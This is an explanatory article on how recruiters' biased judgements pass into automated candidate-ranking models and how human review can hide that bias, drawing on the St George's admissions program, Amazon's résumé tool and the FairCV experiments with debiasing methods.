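# How human feedback in automated candidate ranking can reproduce or mask reviewer bias

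## How recruiters' judgements become scores, and where human review comes in

Automated candidate ranking uses software to score job applicants and put them in order for an employer. Job boards, professional networks and the tracking systems where companies store applications all offer it. Once online forms made applying easy, employers received more résumés than their staff could read, and vendors began to sell tools that predict which applicants deserve attention. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90 per cent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

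Many of these tools use a model that learns from patterns in how recruiters and managers rated, shortlisted or rejected earlier applicants. The people who made those judgements are reviewers, and so are those who check the machine's ranking before the employer acts on it, a step known as human review. If the first group was biased, their bias may pass into the scores. The second group may then remove that bias or only make it look acceptable.

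### One application, from résumé to decision

Suppose a woman applies for a sales job through a company's website. Software extracts the text of her résumé and turns it into features, which are quantities a model can use. These may be plain facts such as years of experience, or an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's content. In a large system, as Zhao and Wei (2026) describe in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, the software then converts the employer's request into structured requirements, retrieves a pool of candidates who roughly match, applies fixed filters such as the right to work, and ranks the remaining candidates, often with a slower model that needs more computing power.

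The ranking is based on a score for each applicant. Pymetrics, a vendor that uses online games to measure traits such as risk-taking, gave each applicant a number between 0 and 1 and in its standard scheme recommended those above 0.5. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) examined Ideal, a résumé-screening tool that gave letter grades from A to D based on the employer's past screening and hiring decisions. A recruiter then reads the list, usually starting near the top, and decides whom to pursue.

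That decision leaves a record. Ideal let hiring managers mark whether they agreed with a grade, and other systems log clicks, messages and invitations. The vendor can then use these records as examples of good and bad applicants when it next trains the model. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) calls this a feedback loop, because decisions at one stage generate data that later influence the other stages. The loop's speed varies. Rieke and Bogen found that recommender systems could update continually, while vendors of custom assessments mostly built a fixed model for each job.

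The record is also hard to interpret. If the recruiter didn't click on the woman's profile, they may have thought her unsuitable or may never have scrolled down to her.

Newer systems add large language models that compare candidates or write reasons for a ranking, and some can search the web and contact people. A person usually still makes the final choice. Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works and found none establishing that software could safely make that choice alone.

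### What the model learns to predict

A label is the value that a model learns to predict for each past applicant. It can be an imitation label, which records a reviewer's own judgement, or an outcome label, which records something that happened after the reviewer's choice. A model that predicted imitation labels perfectly would simply copy the reviewer's judgements.

| Feedback | What the record holds | Kind of label |
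|---|---|---|
| Rating, grade or thumbs-up | A reviewer's opinion of an applicant | Imitation |
| Click, message or shortlisting | A reviewer's choice among the people on the screen | Imitation |
| Interview result | An interviewer's verdict on someone the screener let through | Outcome for the screener, imitation of the interviewer |
| Hire | The employer's final choice | Imitation of whoever made that choice |
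| Performance rating | A supervisor's opinion of an employee | Outcome, but still one person's judgement |
| Sales or length of stay | An event at work | Outcome |

Imitation labels, which record reviewers' behaviour, are plentiful. On ZipRecruiter, a job board, employers could give an applicant a thumbs-up, and the software then looked for similar jobseekers and prompted them to apply. Those who did were shown to the employer with a "great match" badge, which was based on the employer's own earlier reactions. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a LinkedIn system that counts emails, messages and phone calls after an application as positive examples. As Zhao and Wei point out, successful hires are sparse and delayed, while clicks are frequent but weak signals. A developer who needs many examples quickly therefore has a reason to use reviewers'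 behaviour as the label.

Outcome labels are often safer than recruiters' judgements, but the two can overlap. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) examined the public claims of 18 assessment vendors and found that vendors generally let the client choose the target, which might be performance reviews, sales numbers or retention. Reviews can reflect a supervisor's prejudice. Retention involves no rating, but it can still disadvantage a group. Fabris and colleagues point out that workers who face harassment or discrimination may leave sooner, and a model that favours long tenure will score later applicants like them lower. Employers also see job performance only for the people they hired, which is known as the selective labels problem.

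The labels Pymetrics used reflect an employer's choice, though they appear to record an outcome. For each job, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use as positive examples. The label therefore means something close to "resembles the people this employer picked".

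Some developers now train rankers without recruiters' records. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) presents a ranker for platforms with little traffic, which learns from relevance labels that a language model generates on demand. This removes individual recruiters from the training data, but it is unclear what biases the labelling model introduces.

### How large a bias the labels may carry

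This matters because reviewers do not always treat equal applicants equally. Economists test for this with correspondence studies, in which they send employers fictitious applications, assign the names at random, and count the replies. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men received 18 to 28 per cent fewer callbacks than White men with equivalent résumés. For Black men, the gap in callback rates was 5.1 percentage points in management and 1.7 points in office and administrative support.

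Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to discretion. Beliefs about groups have more room to influence an employer who must judge leadership or "fit" from a résumé than one who can check applicants against a test or a certificate. Their best evidence comes from randomly assigned credentials. In jobs with little discretion, an internship in sales and client contact narrowed the gap by 4.1 points, and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7. In jobs with much discretion, neither credential helped one group more than the other. The comparison between types of job is observational, but it suggests that labels from subjective screening will carry more bias.

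Employers also differ in how much they discriminate. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports an experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants.

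Correspondence studies record employers' responses but cannot show whether a person or software made the decision. Some of the companies may already have used screening software. Still, the studies make it hard to treat unaided human screening as a neutral baseline. An employer that switches off a biased ranking tool goes back to human screeners, whose callbacks may show similar gaps.

### From a reviewer's penalty to a model's score

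A simple model shows how such a gap gets into a score. Let each rating be the sum of an applicant's merit, a penalty for members of one group, and random noise:

rating = merit − d × G + noise

Here G is 1 for a member of the group and 0 for anyone else, and d is the number of points reviewers take off. This is label bias, a systematic gap between the labels of equally qualified people from different groups.

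A model that minimises its squared error on these ratings learns the average rating of applicants with a given résumé. The noise averages out to zero. The average of G is the proportion of group members among people with such résumés, which is the same as the probability that this applicant belongs to the group. So the model's score is:

score = expected merit given the résumé − d × probability of group membership given the résumé

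Suppose d = 10 and two applicants' résumés both indicate a merit of 70. Neither résumé states the applicant's group, but the first contains proxies (details that indirectly reveal membership) that make the probability of membership 0.9. For the second applicant, the probability is 0.1. The first applicant loses nine points and scores 61, while the second loses one point and scores 69. Their scores differ by eight points even though group membership was never an input.

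The penalty now depends on the résumé, so someone outside the group who wrote the first résumé would lose the same nine points. If the résumés held no information about membership, both probabilities would be 0.5, each applicant would lose five points, and their order would not change. Deleting the group field therefore helps only to the extent that the remaining text doesn't reveal membership, and résumés contain many clues to it. Names and spoken languages can point to a migration background, and a college or a club can point to race or sex.

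Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, derived a more general version of this result and tested it on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, then biased them by adding points for men and subtracting the same number for women. They trained models on text embeddings of the applications, leaving gender out. Swapping the gender cues in an application (such as names, pronouns and titles) changed the estimated probability that it came from a man by 0.91 on average. Their formula therefore predicted that a model would reproduce about 91 per cent of the added gap, and the measured bias broadly matched this. At the largest setting, where men gained 2.5 points and women lost 2.5 on a scale from 4 to 20, the share of women in the top fifth of the ranking fell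 to almost zero.

Redaction only partly hid gender. A model could separate men from women using the original embeddings with an AUC of 99.6 per cent, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. After Isley and colleagues neutralised the gender cues, the AUC was still 81.3 per cent. They got better results by replacing the embeddings with scores on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. Gender was then hard to predict (61.7 per cent), and the measured bias was close to zero.

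That remedy has a limit. When they simulated evaluators who over-rewarded majors in economics, business and engineering, the quality of the selected class fell, because the rubric itself recorded the major. The experiment also concerned university admissions and applied an artificial bias of the same average size to everyone in a group, whereas real recruiters may penalise some members of a group more than others.

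A gap in the scores does not prove that the labels are biased, either. With no male advantage added, the embedding model rated male versions of an application 0.64 points lower on average than female versions. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualities that correlate with gender, so gender cues served as a proxy for them.

Averaging ratings from more reviewers reduces individual error, but it doesn't remove a penalty that many of them apply to the same group. If one reviewer's ratings scatter by ten points around their mean, the average of 25 independent reviewers scatters by only two. But if all 25 take ten points off the same group, the group's average also drops by ten points, and the model can learn that penalty more easily because there is less noise around it. If only half of them do so, the average penalty is five. The same applies when a vendor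 pools ratings from many employers. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination is spread unevenly across employers, so an employer whose own recruiters apply little or no penalty could buy a model that has learned one from other companies.

### Testing a model against the ratings it copied

Masking means making reviewer bias harder to see or challenge. This can happen when a vendor tests the model on more of the same ratings. In the example above, reviewers gave people with the first kind of résumé an average of 61, though their true merit was 70. Ordinary accuracy testing will favour a model that copies this penalty and scores them 61, because a score of 70 would count as a nine-point error.

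Isley and colleagues had kept the uncorrupted scores, so they could test the models against both those and the biased labels. The models that used embeddings predicted the biased labels better than the rubric model did, but the rubric model predicted the uncorrupted scores most accurately. An employer has no second set of scores to compare with, so it would see only the first result.

Fairness tests can fail in the same way. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews and then checks standard fairness metrics against those same reviews. One common metric is the share of qualified people in each group that the model selects. If biased reviewers pass 60 of 100 able men and 40 of 100 able women, a model that selects exactly those people scores 100 per cent for both groups, because the reviewers' verdict defines who is qualified.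 Measured against actual ability, it selects 60 per cent of the able men and 40 per cent of the able women. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes such a model as showing validity "in predicting a biased outcome".

### What a reviewer of a shortlist can change

Human sign-off can also mask bias. Suppose the recruiter reviewing the earlier applicants, who scored 61 and 69, sees only those above 65. Even if she is fair, she can reject the applicant who scored 69 but can do nothing for the one who scored 61, whose application she never opens. Zhao and Wei note that in ranking systems generally, even a perfect ranking at a late stage cannot include a qualified candidate whom an earlier stage failed to retrieve.

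Positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average, and the software marked 41.8 per cent of applications "do not recommend", or about a thousand for an average position. Bommasani and colleagues treat the mark as equivalent to rejection, since nobody could read so many files by hand. Rieke and Bogen noted in 2018 that hiring tools rarely made the decision to hire but often automated rejections. Even a tool that hides nobody completely can have a similar effect by placing candidates several pages down in the search results.

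The limit is weaker when there are fewer applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which employers shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18 to 31 per cent of the time. A recruiter with 40 applications can read them all, and her review may then correct rankings that are too high or too low, provided she does not defer to the score.

When recruiters review only applicants who score above a cut-off, the records of that review can be misleading. Every person invited to interview has a recruiter's approval on file, so the employer can truthfully say that a human made each of those choices. But recruiters don't see the applicants below the cut-off, so a check of how often recruiters agree with the software leaves those applicants out. The next round of training may still count them as negative examples.

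### Discrimination law and the selection-rate ratio

US law provides a test for discrimination that does not depend on the reviewers' ratings. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and courts recognise two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. In a disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as valid and necessary for the business, but the applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that would serve the employer about as well. The usual warning sign is a low selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by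 that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.67, below the rule-of-thumb threshold of 0.8.

The ratio reveals a gap even when reproducing that gap would raise the model's accuracy score, but it cannot show whether the gap comes from biased labels or from real differences between the applicants. An employer that defends the gap by showing that its model predicts performance reviews faces the same problem, because those reviews may also be biased.

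The result also depends on which applications are grouped together. Across all pymetrics applications from people who reported their race, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for each position, 10.6 per cent of positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The legal weight of such findings has become less certain because a 2025 executive order put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the order's effect on future policy remained unclear.

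## St George's medical school and Amazon: tools built on past selections

In the 1970s a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London began to automate the first stage of choosing its students. Like a large employer, the school had too many written applications to read. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that about 12 people applied for each of the school's 150 places. The school interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70 per cent of those it interviewed. On those figures, about nine in ten of the applicants it rejected never had an interview.

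Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors who read the forms, wrote the program. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* (2019) describes how he studied the way he and his colleagues screened applications, then wrote rules to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. He adjusted the rules until, by 1979, the program's scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

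The panel's gradings were imitation labels, and Franglen did by hand what a training algorithm now does automatically.

### The points the program took away

The national application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. The program used two categories, "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three points on average.

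A first-hand account supports those numbers. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, watched an administrator process a form in November 1986 and asked him to change two of the answers. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that the applicant scored 19 as a white man, enough for an interview, and 37 as a woman who was not white, which meant rejection. Higher scores were evidently worse on the scale he saw. The 18-point difference is exactly the sum of the two penalties. Collier was writing 34 years later, but the match makes it likely that both accounts describe the same rules.

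Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, gives the same number but applies it to non-Caucasian candidates alone. Sixty people are 3 per cent of the applicants, but the school held about 500 interviews, so 60 is equal to 12 per cent of the interview places. If those 60 had done as well at interview as the applicants who were interviewed, about 40 of them would have received offers.

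The use of proxies also affected which applicants lost points. A Black applicant born in London with an English surname could have been classed as Caucasian, while a white applicant with an unfamiliar surname might have lost the full 15 points.

### Why close agreement looked like validation

In 1979 the school had the program and the human assessors grade the same applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum, administrators took the result as proof that the program could replace the assessors. This was a reasonable test if the goal was to do the assessors' work more cheaply, but the program scored better on it by copying their prejudice.

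A rough calculation shows how little the test could reveal. IEEE Spectrum describes the 90 to 95 per cent as how often the program and panel agreed. (Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.) Suppose Franglen had removed the penalties and the school had kept the number of interviews fixed. About 60 rejected applicants would have gained an interview and 60 others would have lost one, changing 120 of 2,000 decisions, or 6 per cent. Agreement with a biased panel could then have fallen by up to six percentage points. The fairer program would have looked less accurate, and the drop would have been no larger than the disagreement the school already accepted.

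Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias and only reflected bias already in the system. That is a fair description of the program in 1979, but automation changed two things. Human assessors differ, so an applicant with a foreign name might once have reached, by chance, one who didn't mark such names down, whereas the program applied its rules to everyone. And once the program did all the screening, the panel stopped producing new gradings, so a change in the assessors' attitudes would no longer have affected the scores unless someone rewrote the rules.

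### Staff who knew, and what they did

Several people had a chance to stop the program. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review some years later, in which staff noticed that name and place of birth affected the score. Franglen assured the committee that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would have only a marginal effect. According to Younge, the school said it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when it was reviewed. These accounts conflict over what the committee knew. If IEEE Spectrum's account is right, Franglen defended the rules by pointing to their origin in past decisions, which should have prompted the committee to examine those decisions.

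The inquiry later criticised staff who knew of the bias for failing to report it, but at least one of them had tried. Collier identifies him as William Evans, the junior administrator who operated the program. Evans raised the discrimination internally in 1984, and a memo records that his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. The manager particularly wanted to keep it from Collier, who was known for his work on racial discrimination. Evans went on processing applications.

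Other staff were in a weaker position to object. Many didn't know what the program contained, and according to IEEE Spectrum, many regarded the machine as beyond question. Collier interviewed applicants and had noticed a handwritten number on each form, which he took to be the score that had decided who was invited. He wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected students and received one reply, which didn't address his concern. The dean told him in a corridor that he wouldn't understand the program. As a reviewer, Collier could see the score but not how the program had produced it, and he never met the applicants it had rejected.

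Collier says that after he reported the school, most colleagues ostracised him and he was told he had given up any chance of becoming a professor. He became one several years later, and eventually received a public apology.

### Why the written program could prove the bias

Collier discovered the penalties by accident, when he walked past an open door while Evans was at work. IEEE Spectrum reports instead that he and a colleague had heard about the internal review, but Collier's account is first-hand. His test was a small correspondence study. When he told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." It is unclear whether he meant an earlier version of the program or the assessors it copied.

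Nobody could have run that test on the old panel. An assessor who saw the same form twice would remember it, and one who rejected a woman with a foreign surname could point to something else in her application. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection. At St George's, automation had hidden the bias from most staff, but the program contained an explicit penalty, which gave Collier and Burke stronger evidence than a suspicious pattern of admissions. They wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race discrimination law, and it opened an inquiry. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was widespread in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into a program.

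### A good record on paper

St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. They found this more worrying than reassuring because it raised the question of what was happening at other schools.

The share of students from a group is a poor substitute for its selection rate. A student body with 12 per cent non-European names would suggest that applicants with such names did well if they made up 5 per cent of all applicants, but badly if they made up 25 per cent. The application form had no question on race, so nobody could routinely compare a group's share of applicants with its share of students.

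According to Younge, the problem also stayed hidden because some non-Caucasian students with good exam grades got in through clearing, the process that fills vacant places after results come out. Their presence made the school look fair even though its screening program was not. Clearing accounted for 37 per cent of the school's non-Caucasian entrants, compared with 11 per cent of its Caucasian entrants. These figures may also indicate that the program had underrated some capable applicants, though they don't show how many of the clearing students it had rejected.

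### What the inquiry changed

The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). The Commission chose not to serve a formal notice ordering the school to stop discriminating. St George's scrapped the program, tried to contact people it might have harmed, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

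The Commission's recommendations dealt largely with human review. It said that everyone involved in selection should find out what a program contains, and that no one should have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted the national form to ask about racial origin. The admissions services began to monitor applicants by race in 1990.

Medical school selection remained unfair after St George's got rid of its biased program. A study of 12,000 applications made in 1997 found that 18 of 27 medical schools had disadvantaged applicants from ethnic minorities (Russell and Laurance, 1998). In another study, covered by The Independent, a European surname predicted a place even better than ethnic origin did. That would make sense if selectors were reacting to the names on the forms, much as the St George's program had. The same researchers found that discrimination had fallen since 1986 and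 found no disadvantage for women.

### Amazon's résumé tool

The public account of Amazon's tool is much thinner. It rests mainly on a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five people who knew the project and spoke anonymously. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built software to find and rate potential recruits. Some of the sources said it gave candidates one to five stars, like products in Amazon's shop. One said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés and hire the top five.

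The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants shared, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

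Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said that this did not rule out other discriminatory patterns, which is consistent with what Isley and colleagues later found when they neutralised gender cues in admissions files. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Gender bias was only part of the reason Amazon gave up the tool. The sources also said that it often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. This is therefore not a case of a company giving up an accurate tool because it was unfair.

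### What Amazon's models were trained to predict

Dastin doesn't say what label the models learned to predict, and whether the case shows reviewer bias depends on that label. A shortage of women in the data isn't enough to make a model penalise the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and recruiters hire 10 per cent of each group. If nothing else separates the groups, penalising the word wouldn't help a model predict hiring, because the people who use it are hired as often as anyone else. If recruiters instead hire only 5 per cent of equally qualified women, the word predicts a lower chance of being hired, and the model reproduces the recruiters' bias.

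A different label could produce the penalty even with fair recruiters. Suppose the model learns to distinguish the 100 people hired from a comparison group that is half female. Only ten of the 100 hires are women, so the word "women's" will be rarer in their résumés than in the comparison group's, and the model will count it against an applicant. The bias would come from who applied and from the choice of comparison group.

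Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, similarly interprets the tool as a search for résumés like those of existing staff. That is plausible, but the Reuters report doesn't confirm it. The Amazon case is good evidence that a model can learn a gender penalty from past applications, but weaker evidence that prejudiced recruiters were the source of that penalty.

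The role of human review is just as uncertain. The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts could be true if Amazon did not count looking at recommendations as evaluation. It is unclear from either account how often recruiters followed the ranking or whether they contacted fewer women as a result. The tool was also meant to search the web for promising people. Someone it overlooked there might never have applied, so there would be no rejection to review.

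### A written penalty and a learned one

At St George's, an investigator could find the penalty in the rules, measure it by changing an answer, and remove it by deleting a line. Amazon's 500 models each covered about 50,000 terms, which could mean as many as 25 million separate weights. Few people would think to check the weights for "executed", though "women's" is an obvious word to check.

The learned penalty would also be harder to test from outside. Collier could change the applicant's race and sex on the screen, but a résumé may not list either. A tester would then have to rewrite the clubs, colleges and phrasing that suggest a woman wrote it, and decide which of those details are also legitimate evidence of skill.

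Although the St George's program was simpler than Amazon's, it went unchallenged for longer. Amazon's staff noticed the problem within about a year of starting work. The St George's program screened applicants for four years before anyone reported it to an outside body, even though the questions about sex and race appeared on the operator's screen.

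## The FairCV experiments: training a model on scores with a known bias

People outside Amazon can't tell how much of the tool's penalty came from its recruiters, because they don't know how those recruiters treated equally able men and women. Peña, Serna and colleagues at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid avoided this problem in *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020) by using synthetic applicants and adding the bias themselves. They created 24,000 profiles, scored each one on merit alone, and then produced further sets of scores that marked down chosen groups. They trained models on the biased scores to see how much of the bias appeared in the rankings. Because they had an unbiased score for every applicant, they didn't have to guess what a fair ranking would look like. Other researchers have since used their dataset, FairCVdb, to test ways of removing bias.

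### How the researchers built the scores

Each profile in the first version has twelve competencies: education, availability, previous experience, a letter of recommendation, and ability in eight languages. It also has a gender, one of three ethnic groups, and a photograph of a real face that matches both. The researchers drew education levels from US census data without separating the groups, so men and women are equally qualified on average. The merit score runs from 0 to 1:

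merit score = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₁₂x₁₂ + β

The x values are the competencies and the α values are their weights, which the researchers set after consulting a recruitment expert. β is a small random amount that lets two identical profiles score slightly differently. For the biased scores, the researchers then applied a penalty:

biased score = merit score − penalty × G

G marks membership of the penalised group, as in the earlier label-bias formula. *Symbolic AI for XAI* (2020), which reuses the profiles, reports a gap of 0.2 between men and women with the same merits, and 0.3 between the highest- and lowest-scoring ethnic groups. The biased scores simulate labels from a reviewer who judges merit consistently and then subtracts a fixed amount for members of the penalised group.

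*Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that gives each profile a name and a short biography. The biographies come from real web pages about people in ten occupations, and each also has a copy without names, pronouns or other explicit signs of gender. This version has three languages instead of eight, and its merit score includes a term for how well the person's occupation suits the job.

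### What the models learned from the biased scores

In the 2020 experiments, Peña and colleagues trained small neural networks on 19,200 profiles, used them to rank the other 4,800, and counted who reached the top 100. They trained separate models for gender bias and ethnic bias.

| Training scores | What the model saw | Men in top 100 | Ethnic groups 1, 2 and 3 in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Competencies, gender and ethnicity | 51% | 33%, 34%, 33% |
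| Biased | Competencies, gender and ethnicity | 87% | 90%, 9%, 1% |
| Biased | Competencies only | 50% | 32%, 34%, 34% |
| Biased | Competencies and face | 77% | 53%, 31%, 16% |
| Biased | Competencies and face, with demographic information removed | 50% | 35%, 30%, 35% |

Half the profiles are female, so 13 women and 87 men in the top 100 give a selection-rate ratio of 0.15. The model given only competencies had no proxy for gender, so it scored men and women alike, as the label-bias formula predicts, even though its training scores were just as biased.

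Adding face data brought much of the gap back, with a ratio of 0.30. The data came from a network trained only to recognise individuals, which reduced each photograph to 20 numbers. Nobody had labelled any of the numbers as gender, but the scoring model learned to infer gender from them because it helped predict the biased scores.

Biographies can have the same effect. Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment*, trained separate models on the competencies, the biographies and the faces. The face model produced the largest gaps for both gender and ethnicity, while the biography model favoured men but produced no gap between ethnic groups. This is probably because the Madrid team that built the dataset matched biographies to profiles by gender but not by ethnicity, whereas real biographies may well reveal both.

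### Removing gender from the representation

Deleting a photograph is easy, but an employer that wants to use the text of a résumé can't delete all of it. Adversarial learning tries to keep the useful information in an input while removing what reveals a person's group. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, use a version with three connected parts:

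1. An encoder turns the application into a list of numbers, known as a representation.
2. A scoring part uses those numbers to predict the applicant's biased score.
3. A gender part uses the same numbers to guess whether the applicant is a man or a woman.

During training, each part changes in the direction that reduces its own error, so the gender part gets better at guessing. The signal that would help it also passes back to the encoder, but the software reverses the sign of that signal on the way. The encoder therefore changes so as to make gender harder to guess, while it continues to supply what the scoring part needs. In effect, it minimises

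score error − λ × gender error

where λ sets how much weight the removal of gender gets. If λ is too small, the gender cues survive, and if it is too large, the encoder may discard useful information as well. The finished ranker needs only the encoder and the scoring part. The training data, however, must record every applicant's gender, which many employers do not hold.

The Madrid team used a related method on the faces. Their detector estimates the probability that a face is male, and training adds a penalty that is zero only when this estimate is 0.9 for every face. The exact value matters little, because a detector that produces the same estimate for every face cannot separate men from women.

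To check the result on the 2023 profiles, Peña and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the scoring model's internal representations. The best classifier was right 89.5 per cent of the time for the biased model. After the team removed gender information from the face data and used biographies without explicit gender, the best accuracy was 54.1 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Men's share of the top 1,000 fell from 72.9 to 52.8 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for a model trained on unbiased scores.

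Ethnicity was harder to remove. The best classifier could still identify an applicant's group 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The team had removed ethnic information from the faces but not from the competencies, which still gave some indication of ethnicity. The most favoured group still had 36.7 per cent of the top 1,000 places, and the least favoured had 30.6 per cent.

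### What removal costs in accuracy

As with the admissions models that Isley and colleagues tested, the loss of accuracy depends on which scores serve as the standard. If the biased scores put women 0.2 below equally qualified men, the predictions of a model that has no information about gender will differ from those scores by about 0.1 on average, however well it measures merit. As expected, the competencies-only model in the 2020 experiments had the largest error of the four that Peña and colleagues compared before they removed demographic information from the face data.

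Removing gender can improve a ranking when it is measured against true merit. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested nine ways of turning biographies into numbers, including GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. On the original biographies, the ordinary GloVe model matched the biased scores most closely, with an average error of 0.029. Removing gender with adversarial learning raised that error to 0.042, but the model's top 100 then included more of the best applicants. The 100 applicants with the highest true scores were 49 men and 51 women. The ordinary model's top 100 included 48 of those men and only 18 of those women. After adversarial learning, it included 42 of the men and 34 of the women, or 76 of the best applicants instead of 66.

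Some of the best men lost their places, which they might see as a drawback of the correction, although weaker men had also gained places because of the penalty on women.

Removing names, pronouns and titles from the biographies improved fairness more than adversarial learning alone. Across the nine methods, the selection-rate ratio in the top 100 ranged from 0.24 to 0.33 with the original biographies, from 0.35 to 0.70 when adversarial learning was added, and from 0.67 to 0.92 when the words were removed instead. Combining the two approaches had no consistent further effect on fairness, and seven of the nine methods still fell below 0.8. A classifier could correctly guess gender from the cleaned biographies about 75 to 80 per cent of the time, so the remaining text still contained many proxies for it. Petkova (2025), in *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, addresses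 such proxies by machine-translating biographies into French and back, which removes stylistic habits while preserving the meaning.

### Training language models on the biased scores

Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models far smaller than those behind today's chatbots. They left the language models unchanged and trained a small network to combine the models' output for each biography with the applicant's competencies. Gender was not among the inputs. They then ranked the 4,800 test profiles and selected the top 500.

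The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mask words that could reveal gender. To find them, the researchers used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each word contributed to a score, and listed the most influential words for men and women in each sector. The lists for women included "husband", "children" and "family", and in education also "psychology" and "health", while the men's list for education had "technology", "engineering" and "economics". The researchers masked the listed words, along with the names, and retrained the scorer. For the second remedy, they left the words in place and used adversarial learning to try to remove gender from the scorer's internal representation.

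The table gives the results for BERT. The last two columns show how many of the men and women who belonged in the top 500 on true merit reached it.

| Training | Men in top 500 | Deserving men found | Deserving women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 48.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Biased scores | 69.4% | 87.6% | 54.8% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 50.8% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial learning | 54.2% | 86.4% | 79.6% |

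RoBERTa followed the same pattern, with men's share at 67.0 per cent without a remedy, 49.0 per cent with masking and 54.6 per cent with adversarial learning. Both remedies brought the selection-rate ratio above 0.8. Masking narrowed the gap more, but adversarial learning selected more of the best applicants overall.

Unexpectedly, the adversarial model found 83 per cent of the deserving applicants, more than the 78.2 per cent found by the model trained on unbiased scores. Hiding gender can prevent a model from learning the penalty, but that alone shouldn't make training on biased scores work better than training on unbiased ones. Peña and colleagues suggest that the method made the scorer rely more on other features. It may also have made training more stable in ways unrelated to bias. Applying the method to the unbiased scores as well would help to separate the two explanations.

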